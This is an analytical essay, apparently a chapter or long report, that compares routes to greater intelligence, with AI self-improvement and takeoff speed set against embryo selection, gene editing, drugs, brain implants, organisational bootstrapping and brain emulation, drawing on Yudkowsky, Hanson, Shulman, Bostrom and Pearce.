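Yudkowsky also argues that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. People with Williams syndrome, who lack a small part of chromosome 7, tend to be talkative and extremely sociable but struggle with arithmetic and puzzles about shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes this to signals from the front of their cortex having too much influence, because the back is unusually small while the front is close to normal size. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning against trying to make people cleverer by enlarging the frontal lobes. Even if the first change worked, each later one would be made to a brain that was already further from the one that evolved.

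The example doesn't prove much. People with the syndrome may owe their fluency partly to practice, and a disorder caused by missing genes is weak evidence about the effects of a careful addition. Brains also adapt well to some changes, and many people recover abilities after serious injuries. But a brain that compensates for damage might also cancel out an enhancement.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter considers an extreme form of enhancement, in which scientists scan a person neuron by neuron and gradually upgrade the resulting emulation. They would need more computing power than a brain has, very detailed records of its activity and a good understanding of how it produces intelligence. Yudkowsky expects that someone would use part of this technology to build an AI before anyone finished the upgrade. He compares this to building a Boeing 747 from scratch, which would be easier than enlarging a bird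 to the same size. The AI could then upgrade the person.

The chapter also sets a high bar for useful enhancement. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would produce someone no smarter than many people already alive, so a funder might do better to hire one of them. Enhancement would make the hardest problems easier only if it worked on people who were already exceptional. Yudkowsky said he might switch jobs if someone found a technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

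His argument is strongest against the extreme case. It is weaker against genetic selection, which needs none of the technology on his list because it relies on statistical links between genes and test scores, not a theory of how the brain works.

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, say they think enhanced people could no more compete with a superintelligence than cyborg horses could have competed with the Model T Ford in 1908. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers would not have built one before the racing car, even with a 20-year head start. One difficulty with enhancing people is that nobody knows the "data format" in which a brain stores beliefs and skills, so nobody can load new ones directly. If scientists began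 to work it out, AI researchers might find a use for the half-understood results before anyone could use them to enhance people. Yudkowsky and Soares still support research on enhancement, because smarter people might help find a way out of the danger.

The comparison with horses illustrates their view more than it supports it. It assumes that AI has already reached the stage cars had reached in 1908, with a basic design that works and plenty of room for improvement. Fifty years earlier, buying a faster horse would have been a better way to travel faster by road.

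### Access without understanding

AI developers don't know what each part of a neural network is for, the way Ford's engineers knew the parts of the Model T, because they choose the network's overall design but leave the individual weights to training. They can read all trillion weights without knowing which ones make the network good at algebra.

In 1998, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that designing a new mind was easier than untangling an evolved one. Another member asked whether "designing" could mean evolving an AI with genetic algorithms, which breed programs by trial and error. Yudkowsky said it couldn't, and that someone had to work out what the brain does and how, then deliberately program it into a computer. An evolved AI would be no easier to untangle than a brain. For the same reason, he recommended neural networks, now the standard method, only as a last resort. He later imagined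 an AI made of clean, separate modules that could upgrade itself a billion times in a row with a guarantee that every step was correct, which nobody can give for today's networks.

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside. By the end of 2026, researchers could work out what many individual neurons and patterns of activity represent, and could change a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing some of them. They could not explain everything a leading model does, or make it much more capable by editing its weights by hand.

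But developers can perform most of the seven operations, such as saving, copying, testing and speeding up a network, without knowing how it works. They can also improve it through training, as long as they have some way to score its answers. Other parts of an AI system, including the program that runs the training, are ordinary code, so an AI that is good at programming can read and improve them directly.

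Full access also makes networks easier to study. A researcher can switch off one artificial neuron, give the network the same question and see what changes, then switch the neuron back on and try the next. Neuroscientists can do very little of this in people.

The objection still weakens the premise. If AI improves by trial and error, each step is less reliable than a planned redesign would be. Training a network in one skill can damage another, and a saved copy helps only if someone notices the damage. Some improvements can't be made by adjusting an existing network, so developers have to train a new one, which is expensive.

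The success of neural networks also counts against part of the 747 argument. Engineers built today's AI without first understanding how intelligence works, which is closer to breeding birds than to designing an aircraft. So ignorance of how the brain works doesn't by itself show that enhancing it will fail. But AI developers have an important advantage over researchers trying to enhance brains, because they can make thousands of quick attempts and throw away the failures.

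### The barrier to starting and the barrier to continuing

Human enhancement has the great advantage of starting with a working mind. Any healthy adult can already talk, plan, learn a new job and get around a strange city. AI researchers had to create such abilities from nothing. In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky calls building a mind tougher than anything else. *The Plan to Singularity* predicts that it will take more genius than any other breakthrough in history, and repeats an estimate by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects".

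Self-improvement is harder to start with AI than with human enhancement, even if each later round is easier. Suppose AI research takes 70 years to produce a system that can help improve its successor, and each round then takes six months. Suppose human enhancement can begin immediately, with each round taking 25 years.

| Rounds completed | Years needed by AI | Years needed by human enhancement |
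|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 71 | 50 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 75 |
| 10 | 75 | 250 |

Enhancement leads for two rounds and then falls far behind. The example still favours enhancement, because it leaves out enhancement's own starting barriers. Nobody could select embryos before doctors had developed in vitro fertilisation and geneticists had learned to read DNA cheaply.

AI developers do most of the initial work only once, because each new system can reuse the code, data and methods behind the last one. Families and schools have to raise and educate every enhanced child from the beginning.

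AI systems already help write the code for their successors, so developers have overcome at least part of the starting barrier. They could still meet another if neural networks stopped improving well short of superintelligence, because the next advance might need an invention as difficult as the first. Supporters of human enhancement could reasonably point to this risk. They could also argue that an enhanced person starts with a full set of human values, which developers have to create in an AI, but that is an argument about safety rather than speed.

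### How much of the delay comes from law and ethics

Some of the delay in changing brains comes from law and regulation. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky says one of his worries about relying on enhancement is that regulators won't approve experiments on people. In 2002 he offered his old ideas for enhancement to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on the work, provided there was some way to resolve the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration.

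We can estimate how much this matters by imagining a government with no such laws and no scruples. Drug research would speed up most. The government could give large doses to thousands of people at once, without waiting for approval or volunteers, and might learn in months what now takes years. Implants would speed up less, because surgeons could operate on healthy people at will but the patients would still have to heal and practise. Most of the delay in genetic enhancement would remain, because the children would still have to grow up.

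Even a ruthless government could not copy a successful adult or restore a ruined brain from a backup. It would also want much of the evidence regulators demand now, because a drug that raised test scores for a year and then caused dementia would be useless to it. It could discover the dementia only by waiting.

AI can be improved quickly partly because the law allows it. A government could require developers to spend six months testing each new system before using it to build the next. The engineering would be no harder, but each round of improvement would take at least six months.

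### Which differences would last

The table compares the routes as they stand now, except for brain emulation. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so that column assumes that someone has.

| Operation | AI | Brain emulation | Genes | Drugs and implants | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the state | Every weight, but only part of its meaning | Every simulated connection | The DNA, but not the brain it will produce | Coarse scans or a small sample of neurons | Records and interviews |
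| Make a change | Any weight, usually through training | Any simulated part | Embryo DNA, before the brain forms | Chemistry across the brain, or a few sites | Rules, tools and staff |
| Test it | Hours to months | Hours to months | Most of a childhood | Months to years | Months to years |
| Undo a failure | Reload a saved copy | Reload a saved copy, which might amount to killing the later person | Impossible once the child has grown | Stop the drug or remove the device, though damage may remain | Restore the old rules, though staff may have left |
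| Copy a success | Exactly, within minutes or hours | Exactly, within minutes or hours | Repeat in each embryo, then raise the child | Repeat in each patient | Teach each new group |
| Try variants in parallel | As many as the chips allow | As many as the chips allow | One per child | One per volunteer | One per group |
| Run it faster | Use faster chips | Use faster chips | Very little | Very little | Cut delays between people, who think no faster |

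The differences in copying, backups and speed are fundamental. If a mind is data on a general-purpose computer, anyone with access can copy it exactly or move it to a faster machine. A living person's mind depends on the cells of one brain, and better medicine won't change that. The long wait for results from embryo selection is almost as fundamental, because the method works by influencing how a brain grows.

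Brains are hard to read and change because current techniques are limited. No known law of physics rules out an instrument that could map every connection in a living brain, or another that could adjust them one at a time. But a map that complete would provide much of what an emulation needs, so scientists who had one might switch to software. Solving the worst engineering problem of the human-paced routes could therefore turn one of them into a machine-like route. Current techniques also limit how well developers understand neural networks. Better interpretability would add to AI's advantage, because developers could plan changes that they now have to find by trial and error.

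Some tests are faster to run on software than on a brain, but others are not. A computer can put a thousand questions to a neural network faster than a psychologist can put them to a person. But testing whether a mind makes good decisions over ten years takes ten years on any route to greater intelligence, unless developers can build a simulation realistic enough to replace the outside world.

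## Genetic and medical routes to higher human intelligence

Genes account for much of the difference in intelligence between people who grow up in similar conditions. Parents who choose among several embryos could therefore expect a slightly more intelligent child than chance would give them, and a few companies already offer this service. Later techniques might raise intelligence far more. But even a very large gain would happen only once unless the people who benefit go on to produce the next gain, which they can't do until they grow up.

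### Polygenic scores

A variant is a difference in DNA that some people carry and others don't. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, gives the example of variants that increase height, where one copy adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre.

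Clinics can work out the same kind of score for an embryo. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. Embryo selection means taking a few cells from each embryo, reading their DNA and transferring the embryo with the highest score. It doesn't alter DNA, so it can only choose among the children a couple might have had anyway.

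Researchers rate a polygenic score by how much of the variance in IQ it explains. IQ has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points, and its variance is the square of that, 225. A score that explains 10% of the variance accounts for 22.5. Only about half of that, 11.25, remains among siblings, because they have the same parents and are more alike genetically than strangers. The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would therefore have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, the square root of 11.25.

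### What choosing the best embryo gains

The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is a simple product:

expected gain = E(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among a couple's embryos. E(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws, E(n) is about 1.54.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They found an average gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, using a spread of 7.5 IQ points and 10 million simulated couples, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). A spread of 7.5 points would require a genetic score that explains half of all the variance in IQ, and no existing score comes near that. The table compares this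 score with one that explains 10%.

| Embryos to choose from | E(n) | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points | Gain with a score explaining 10% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 10.9 |

Extra embryos soon add little. Going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, and no couple can produce 1,000 by IVF. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, calls even ten healthy embryos optimistic. Porneso says ranking doesn't work with fewer than five because sibling embryos are too similar, but the formula for expected gain has no such threshold, and two embryos give about half the gain of five.

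The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but many embryos don't. If each has a 50% chance and the parents try them in ranked order until one succeeds, they will often end up with their second or third choice, and the expected gain from ten embryos falls by about a quarter.

### How strong the scores are

Everything else in the calculation is fairly certain, so disputes about the size of the gain are mostly about s. Researchers have to compare siblings to measure s properly. Parents who did well at school pass on their genes, but they also tend to provide more money, books and help with homework. A score can reflect these advantages when researchers compare strangers, but the advantages don't differ between two embryos of the same couple. Emily Merchant, in an article from UC Davis, says the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variance among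 unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* draws on a large study of siblings, which found that an ideal genetic score could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then add about 6 IQ points. The best score in the critique explains only 4.9%, which gives 3.6 points by the same formula. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an earlier and more hopeful analysis, puts the upper limit at 33% and the gain at 9 points.

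Companies now say they have passed the lower limit. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model using about 7 million variants that the American startup Nucleus released in September 2026. When the company tested the model on about 40,000 British siblings, it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. Nucleus expects the best of ten embryos to score 7.2 points above the average one, which is close to what the formula gives for 19%.

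A model can exceed the 14% limit without contradicting the sibling study. UK Biobank, the database behind much of this work, tested its volunteers' reasoning with only 13 questions, and results on such a short test vary a good deal from day to day. If 60% of the variance in results reflects lasting differences in ability, a model that explains 14% of the variance in results explains about 23% of the variance in ability. Rarer genetic variants, which older studies mostly left out, could raise the limit further.

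| Share of variance explained | Expected gain, best of ten | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 3.6 points | Best existing score, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* |
| 14% | 6 points | The same critique's upper limit |
| 19% | 7.2 points | Nucleus's model, in Radar Digital |
| 33% | 9 points | Upper limit in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* |
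| 50% | 11.5 points | The spread that Shulman and Bostrom used |

### What firms sell and what geneticists dispute

Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that Nucleus launched a $5,999 service in June 2025 that predicts intelligence as well as disease risks, baldness and left-handedness. A rival, Heliospect, could raise a child's IQ by about 3 to 7 points, according to *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of the technology. These figures fit the formula. Nucleus also publishes a figure of 14.3 points for ten embryos, but this is the predicted difference between the best and the worst, so it overstates the gain over choosing an embryo without the predictions.

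In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which US advertisers run to regulate themselves, decided that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. A rough calculation supports the decision. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 11 points, a couple using Nucleus's model to choose between two embryos would pick the one with the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

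The main professional bodies oppose the practice. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening even for disease, and its full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), rejects screening for nonmedical traits. The European fertility society ESHRE calls predictions for individuals highly unreliable. That unreliability is a good reason for a couple not to pay for screening, but it matters less for the average intelligence of a large group, because errors in predicting individual children mostly cancel out.

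Errors that all the predictions share don't cancel out. Most studies used people of European ancestry, and Porneso explains that the resulting scores work less well for everyone else. Scores can also lose accuracy as societies change. Porneso suggests that a score for educational success among sixteenth-century women would predict nothing about women today. Any score used on an embryo now comes from people who grew up decades ago, and the child will grow up in a different environment.

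*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also describes an unexplained result. In an analysis of UK Biobank by Young and colleagues, variants associated with higher IQ in their carriers tended to be associated with lower IQ in the carriers' children, after the researchers adjusted for what the children inherited. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. If the pattern is real, some of the gain from selection might disappear a generation later. According to the critique, a problem with the scores is more likely. No child selected for IQ has grown up and taken an adult test, so every figure for the gain is still a prediction.

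Porneso describes geneticists as divided, partly because some of them helped found these companies. But the two sides' estimates of what selection can do now differ by only a few IQ points. A gain of either three or seven points is well within the ordinary range of differences between siblings.

### Iterated embryo selection

Ordinary embryo selection allows one choice per generation. Iterated embryo selection would pack many generations of choices into a few years, before anyone was born. Carl Shulman first described its current form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. It would work like this:

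1. Technicians make a batch of embryos, read their DNA and keep those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought could take six months or less.
3. They combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make a new batch.
4. They repeat the process as often as they like and transfer an embryo to a womb only at the end.

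Repeated embryo selection could, in theory, produce large gains. If each round picked the best of ten embryos and the standard deviation stayed at 7.5 IQ points, five rounds would add 58 points and ten rounds 115. If the genetic score used for selection explained only 10% of the variance in intelligence, ten rounds would still add about 52 points. Ten rounds would take five years at six months each.

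These totals are upper bounds. With each round of selection, more of the embryos carry the better version of each variant, which leaves less variation to choose from. If the spread shrank by 10% each round, ten rounds would add about 75 points instead of 115. Crossing close relatives also brings together harmful variants that do little damage on their own. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this would require either many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful variants.

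The scores would also become less accurate. Many variants in a score don't affect intelligence themselves but usually sit near one that does, and parents tend to pass on the two together. Each time a cell makes eggs or sperm, it reshuffles its DNA and can separate the two. After ten rounds, technicians might be selecting many variants that are no longer paired with one that affects intelligence.

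A gain of 115 points is also far outside anything geneticists have observed. It is more than seven standard deviations. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a trillion would be that far above average, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. Adding up the small effects of genetic variants works well among ordinary people, but nobody knows whether it would work in someone with thousands more helpful variants than any human has had.

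Selecting cells instead of embryos might be quicker. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay by an advocate of enhancing people before anyone builds superhuman AI, estimates that selection on cultured cells could raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations within a few months. With a score that explains at least a ninth of the variance in IQ, each standard deviation of the score is worth about a third of a standard deviation of IQ, so ten are worth about 50 IQ points. This estimate uses the score's accuracy among unrelated people. If the score explained only 4.9% of the variance within families, the same selection would add about 33 points.

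None of these methods is available yet. Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but human eggs and sperm are harder to make. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a forecasting poll whose median date for the first baby from such cells is 2033 or 2036, depending on the version of the entry. The main bottleneck, according to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes a cell uses. If these marks are wrong, even a cell with excellent genes can fail to grow into a healthy baby.

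Lab-made eggs would first improve ordinary embryo selection, by letting a couple choose among a hundred embryos instead of ten. With a genetic score that explains 10% of the variation in intelligence, the expected gain would rise from about 5 IQ points to 8. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another embryo-testing company, calls lab-made eggs a priority for this reason.

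### Editing embryos

Gene editing could give a child helpful variants that neither parent carries, but current work has more modest aims. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, is testing its editing technique on cells and wants to repair genes that cause disease. Such a disease may come from a single, well-understood faulty gene. A large rise in IQ would need many edits to the same embryo (multiplex editing), which Anomaly thinks "may be quite a few years away".

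If each edit to a variant that affects intelligence adds 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points takes 75 such edits. Selection works even if a variant is only a neighbour of the one that affects intelligence, because the embryo inherits both, but editing the neighbour alone does nothing. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in these scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. If only one edit in three changes a variant that affects intelligence, the embryo needs 225 edits. Even if each edit had a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all 225 were harmless would be about 10%.

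With better data and more precise tools, gene editing would involve less guesswork and do less damage. But an edited baby would still take as long as any other to grow up and become a scientist.

### Editing adults, and drugs

Editing the brains of living adults would avoid that wait. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists several reasons why it would achieve less than editing an embryo. The editing molecules have to reach billions of cells inside the skull, will miss many of them, and can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing and are inactive in adults, and some of the periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. The essay's optimistic upper limit on the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. No trial has shown that editing can make a healthy adult more intelligent.

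In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and colleagues bred mice with extra copies of the gene for a receptor that helps brain cells form memories. The mice learned better, but later work found that they were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, suggests that people who wanted the extra copies could also add a variant of another gene that dulls pain. He admits that such corrections would soon multiply. The mice carried the extra copies from conception, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a brain that had already developed.

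Drugs are much easier to try. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, help tired people stay alert, and stimulants can give rested adults small gains on some tests of attention and memory. No known drug turns an average researcher into an outstanding one. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* dismisses the whole category with one word, "weaksauce", rather than an argument, but the modest results so far give little reason to disagree.

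Pearce's more useful objection is that drugs wear off and their benefits don't accumulate. Someone who takes a pill every day for ten years gets roughly the same help each day, while ten successive changes to the genes might each add something. A drug could still speed up research on better drugs, but only slightly. If a new drug normally takes ten years to develop and an existing pill makes the researchers 3% more productive, the new drug arrives about three and a half months early.

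### A jump or a loop

Ten rounds of iterated embryo selection all belong to the first cycle of a self-improvement loop, because the technicians doing the work are no smarter in the tenth round than in the first. That cycle ends when the resulting child has grown up, trained as a scientist and found a better method.

Gains can also accumulate over generations without recursion. If every generation used today's methods and gained 5 points, four generations would gain 20 points in about a century. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and larger effects to build up later. The process would be recursive only if the more intelligent generations improved the methods, so that their children gained more than 5 points.

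A single jump could still matter a great deal. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If 1% of parents used a method that added 5 points, the number of children above 145 would rise by about 2%. If the method added 50 points instead, most of the selected children would be above 145, and the total number above 145 would be more than five times what it would be without the method. This could change science profoundly if IQ still predicts scientific ability at that level, but the effect would not begin until about two decades after the first births.

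In an online debate, one writer proposed that gene editing could bring on a fast takeoff in biological intelligence, and thought this might happen before AI had a takeoff of its own. The writer compared editing genes to an AI rewriting its own code. Others replied that each round of editing would take at least 12 years, even if children began useful research at that age, while an AI might build its successor in weeks or months. One participant concluded that biology might offer a single large leap in intelligence but no fast takeoff.

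Another participant objected that the 12 years is not fixed, since the genes that control how quickly children mature could also be changed. But a more capable brain might need a longer childhood. Human children already take much longer to mature than young chimpanzees. Scientists also need years of training, which faster physical growth wouldn't replace. The participants also disagreed about the limits of selection. One pointed to dogs and farm animals, whose traits have gone far beyond those of their wild ancestors. This is fair evidence that human intelligence could rise a long way, but breeders needed thousands of years to produce those changes.

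Enhanced people might also abandon the biological route. Several participants expected them to find it easier to write an intelligent program than to keep redesigning their children's brains.

### Pearce's biological explosion

The philosopher David Pearce argues that biology could produce its own intelligence explosion. He agrees that changing embryos would be too slow, and expects the gains from designer babies to play out over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. The explosion he describes depends instead on adults who edit their own genes. These "biohackers" would use AI to predict what a change would do, make the change, and then use their improved minds to design the next one.

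This would be a true improvement loop, with no need to wait for a new generation to grow up between rounds. Pearce recognises that a proper trial of a major genetic change in people would take decades, and that a change which helps one person might not help another, because everyone except identical twins has different genes. He expects biohackers to skip the trials, much as some people now experiment with unlicensed drugs.

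Biohackers who skipped the trials would still have to wait for slow side effects to appear, unless computers could predict them reliably. Pearce relies on such predictions and suggests that quantum computers might run the simulations. But a simulation that could show how hundreds of genetic changes affect a person's reasoning would have to model a working brain in great detail. It would nearly be a brain emulation, which is easier to improve than a biological brain.

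His timetable has also held up poorly. In 2012 he expected that by the end of the following decade every health-conscious citizen would know the broad layout of their genome, and that home gene-editing kits would be very cheap. Reading DNA has become cheap, but nobody can buy a kit that safely edits the brain. The idea of a loop among adults doesn't depend on those dates and is still the best case for a quick biological route.

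### What would shorten the loop most

The table gives rough times for one full round under different assumptions. It allows 21 years from conception to the end of a scientist's training and five years for that scientist to find the next improvement.

| Method | Selection or treatment | Growing up and training | Finding the next improvement | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated selection, ten six-month rounds | 5 years | 21 years | 5 years | 31 years |
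| The same, with two-week selection rounds | 5 months | 21 years | 5 years | 26 years |
| The same as the first, with scientists who work twice as fast | 5 years | 21 years | 2.5 years | 28.5 years |
| Gene editing that works in adult scientists | 1 year | 2 years to adjust and retrain | 5 years | 8 years |

Faster selection and faster research each save only a few years. A treatment that made trained adults better at research would save by far the most time. A convincing trial would show healthy scientists getting better at solving new problems, keeping that improvement for years, and improving again after another treatment. The second improvement matters because a treatment that works only once produces a one-time gain, however quickly it acts.

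Eight-year rounds of adult editing would still be slow compared with an AI system that developers can retrain in months. Three rounds would take 24 years, a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Adult editing might also reach its limit early. If it can add at most 45 points and each round adds 15, the gains stop after three rounds unless someone finds a different method. Selecting embryos or cells could in theory go much further, but each new generation of scientists would still need two decades to grow up and train.

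## Brain implants, organisations and brain emulation

Implants, organisations and brain emulations can all improve without waiting for children to be born and grow up. Implants and organisations still improve slowly, for other reasons, so "human-paced" may not be the right name for what makes a route slow. Progress on emulation would be slow until the first one worked, but could then become very fast.

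### What an implant reads and writes

A brain implant picks up the electrical activity of neurons near its electrodes. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, places a small device in the skull and uses a surgical robot to insert its flexible electrode threads into the brain. Software then detects activity linked to intended movements and turns it into computer commands, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. A paralysed person can move a cursor this way. The electrodes sit in the motor cortex, which controls movement, so they don't give access to the person's thoughts in general.

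Other implants write to the brain by sending current into it. Some relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants let many deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. But nobody can write a fact or a skill to the brain this way, because nobody knows the format in which the brain stores them. Bostrom, as summarised in *SRG 4*, thinks there is no standard format, since each brain represents concepts in its own way.

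Engineers measure how fast an implant reads in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so someone who correctly picks one of 1,024 squares on a screen every second produces 10 bits per second. In a 2017 Stanford study of three paralysed volunteers, the best reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The American company Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its device in its *Clinical Study*. It says this is 10 to 20 times what people have achieved in trials by Neuralink and the research group BrainGate, which would put those trials at roughly 10 to 20 bits per second.

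| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Best volunteer in the 2017 Stanford study | 3.7 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink and BrainGate trials, from Paradromics' comparison | About 10 to 20 |
| Ordinary speech | About 40 |
| Paradromics' device in the company's own test | More than 200 |
| Signals from one eye to the brain | About 10 million |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The figure for the eye counts raw signals, most of which the brain discards, while the figure for a mouse counts only correct choices. Paradromics (2026) had not yet started its study in people when it presented its benchmark, so the 200 bits describe only what the hardware can carry.

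Even so, the table shows why Bostrom doubts that implants will lead to superintelligence. Eyes already deliver far more information than anyone can think about, and a healthy person can express ideas faster by talking than with any implant tested in people so far. The limit is therefore how much the brain can process. An implant could offer perfect recall or instant arithmetic, but a phone already provides most of the benefit without surgery.

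A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much a faster connection could help:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that share gets. Suppose a scientist spends 10% of the day typing, clicking and looking things up. If an implant made all of that instant, the scientist would finish the day's work only 1.11 times as fast, because the other 90%, spent thinking, talking and waiting for experiments, would take as long as before.

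The argument is weaker against an implant that changes how the brain thinks, perhaps by letting someone hold more ideas in mind at once. Such an implant would speed up part of the 90%. But its designers would need to write to the brain much more precisely than they can now.

### Surgery, healing and trials

Neuralink's progress shows how long one round takes. In May 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the company to test its device in people, and the first patient received one in January 2024. By January 2026 there were 21 participants worldwide. Seven people had the operation at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026 the total had passed 30, and the FDA had approved the first American pivotal trial of such an implant, a late-stage trial that can support an application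 to sell it.

That trial will follow each participant for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). Even if surgeons had operated on every participant on the day of the approval, the last check-up would come in November 2028, almost five years after the first patient's operation. The company can design its next model in the meantime, but it will have to implant that model in people too and check whether it still works years later.

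The participants also have a much stronger reason to accept the risk of brain surgery than a healthy scientist would. An implant may let someone who can't move or speak write to their family, while the scientist would only gain a replacement for a computer mouse.

The software that interprets a brain implant's signals improves faster than the rest of the system because engineers can update it without another operation. Only 10 to 15% of the electrodes in Neuralink's first patient were working, but Musk said his engineers still achieved twice the world record with them, though Popular Science couldn't tell which record he meant. In the second patient, 39% worked. Better software can extract more information from a weak signal, but it can't recover activity that no electrode picked up.

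Musk expects people and machines to merge eventually, as the journalist Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge*. If the electronic half did most of the thinking, progress through implants would speed up considerably, because the electronics could sit in a data centre and be improved without surgery. Suppose the electronics did 95% of the work and became 1,000 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the pair would work about 20 times as fast. Almost all the remaining time would be spent waiting for the person, and leaving the person out would make the system another 50 times faster. This kind of merger would therefore be a version of the machine route, and anyone who wanted faster progress would have a reason to remove the person.

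### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Better organisation can make groups of people more capable without surgery, as printing, currency and the joint-stock company did. Scientists and programmers also use their existing methods and tools to make better ones, so each improvement can help produce the next.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a series of blog posts from 2008 in which the two argued about how far such loops can go. "Foom" is their word for AI improving itself extremely quickly. Hanson says that one tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, all three can improve quickly together. He thinks at most three bursts of this kind of improvement in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of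 the world economy.

His test case is Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer. In 1962, when few people had ever used a computer, Engelbart proposed computer tools to make people better at solving problems. His team would build the tools and use them in its own work to build better ones, a strategy he called bootstrapping. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext, video conferencing and shared documents.

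Engelbart's team probably had as good a chance as any human team of pulling far ahead of everyone else. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century decades early, he knew in detail what its tools would look like, and he had skilled people using their tools to build better ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As Hanson observes, the team's tools don't seem to have made it extraordinarily productive even at improving those tools.

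Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few great insights. These improvements usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool. He doubts that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. On this view, a small group that keeps its inventions to itself will fall behind everyone else, who can buy, copy and build on each other's work. Hanson asks why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

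Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, and titles one of his chapters *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document, but it doesn't improve the brain that does the inventing. By Amdahl's law, if tools make a third of a team's work ten times faster, the team works 1.43 times as fast overall, and making that third a thousand times faster raises the figure only to 1.5. A system that could improve its own thinking would leave much less of the work at its original speed, or none.

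Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about why humans gained a much larger lead over chimpanzees than the first farmers and industrialists gained over their neighbours. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. Hanson attributes it to how easily innovations leaked to competitors, since chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had learned, but people could copy a plough or a steam engine.

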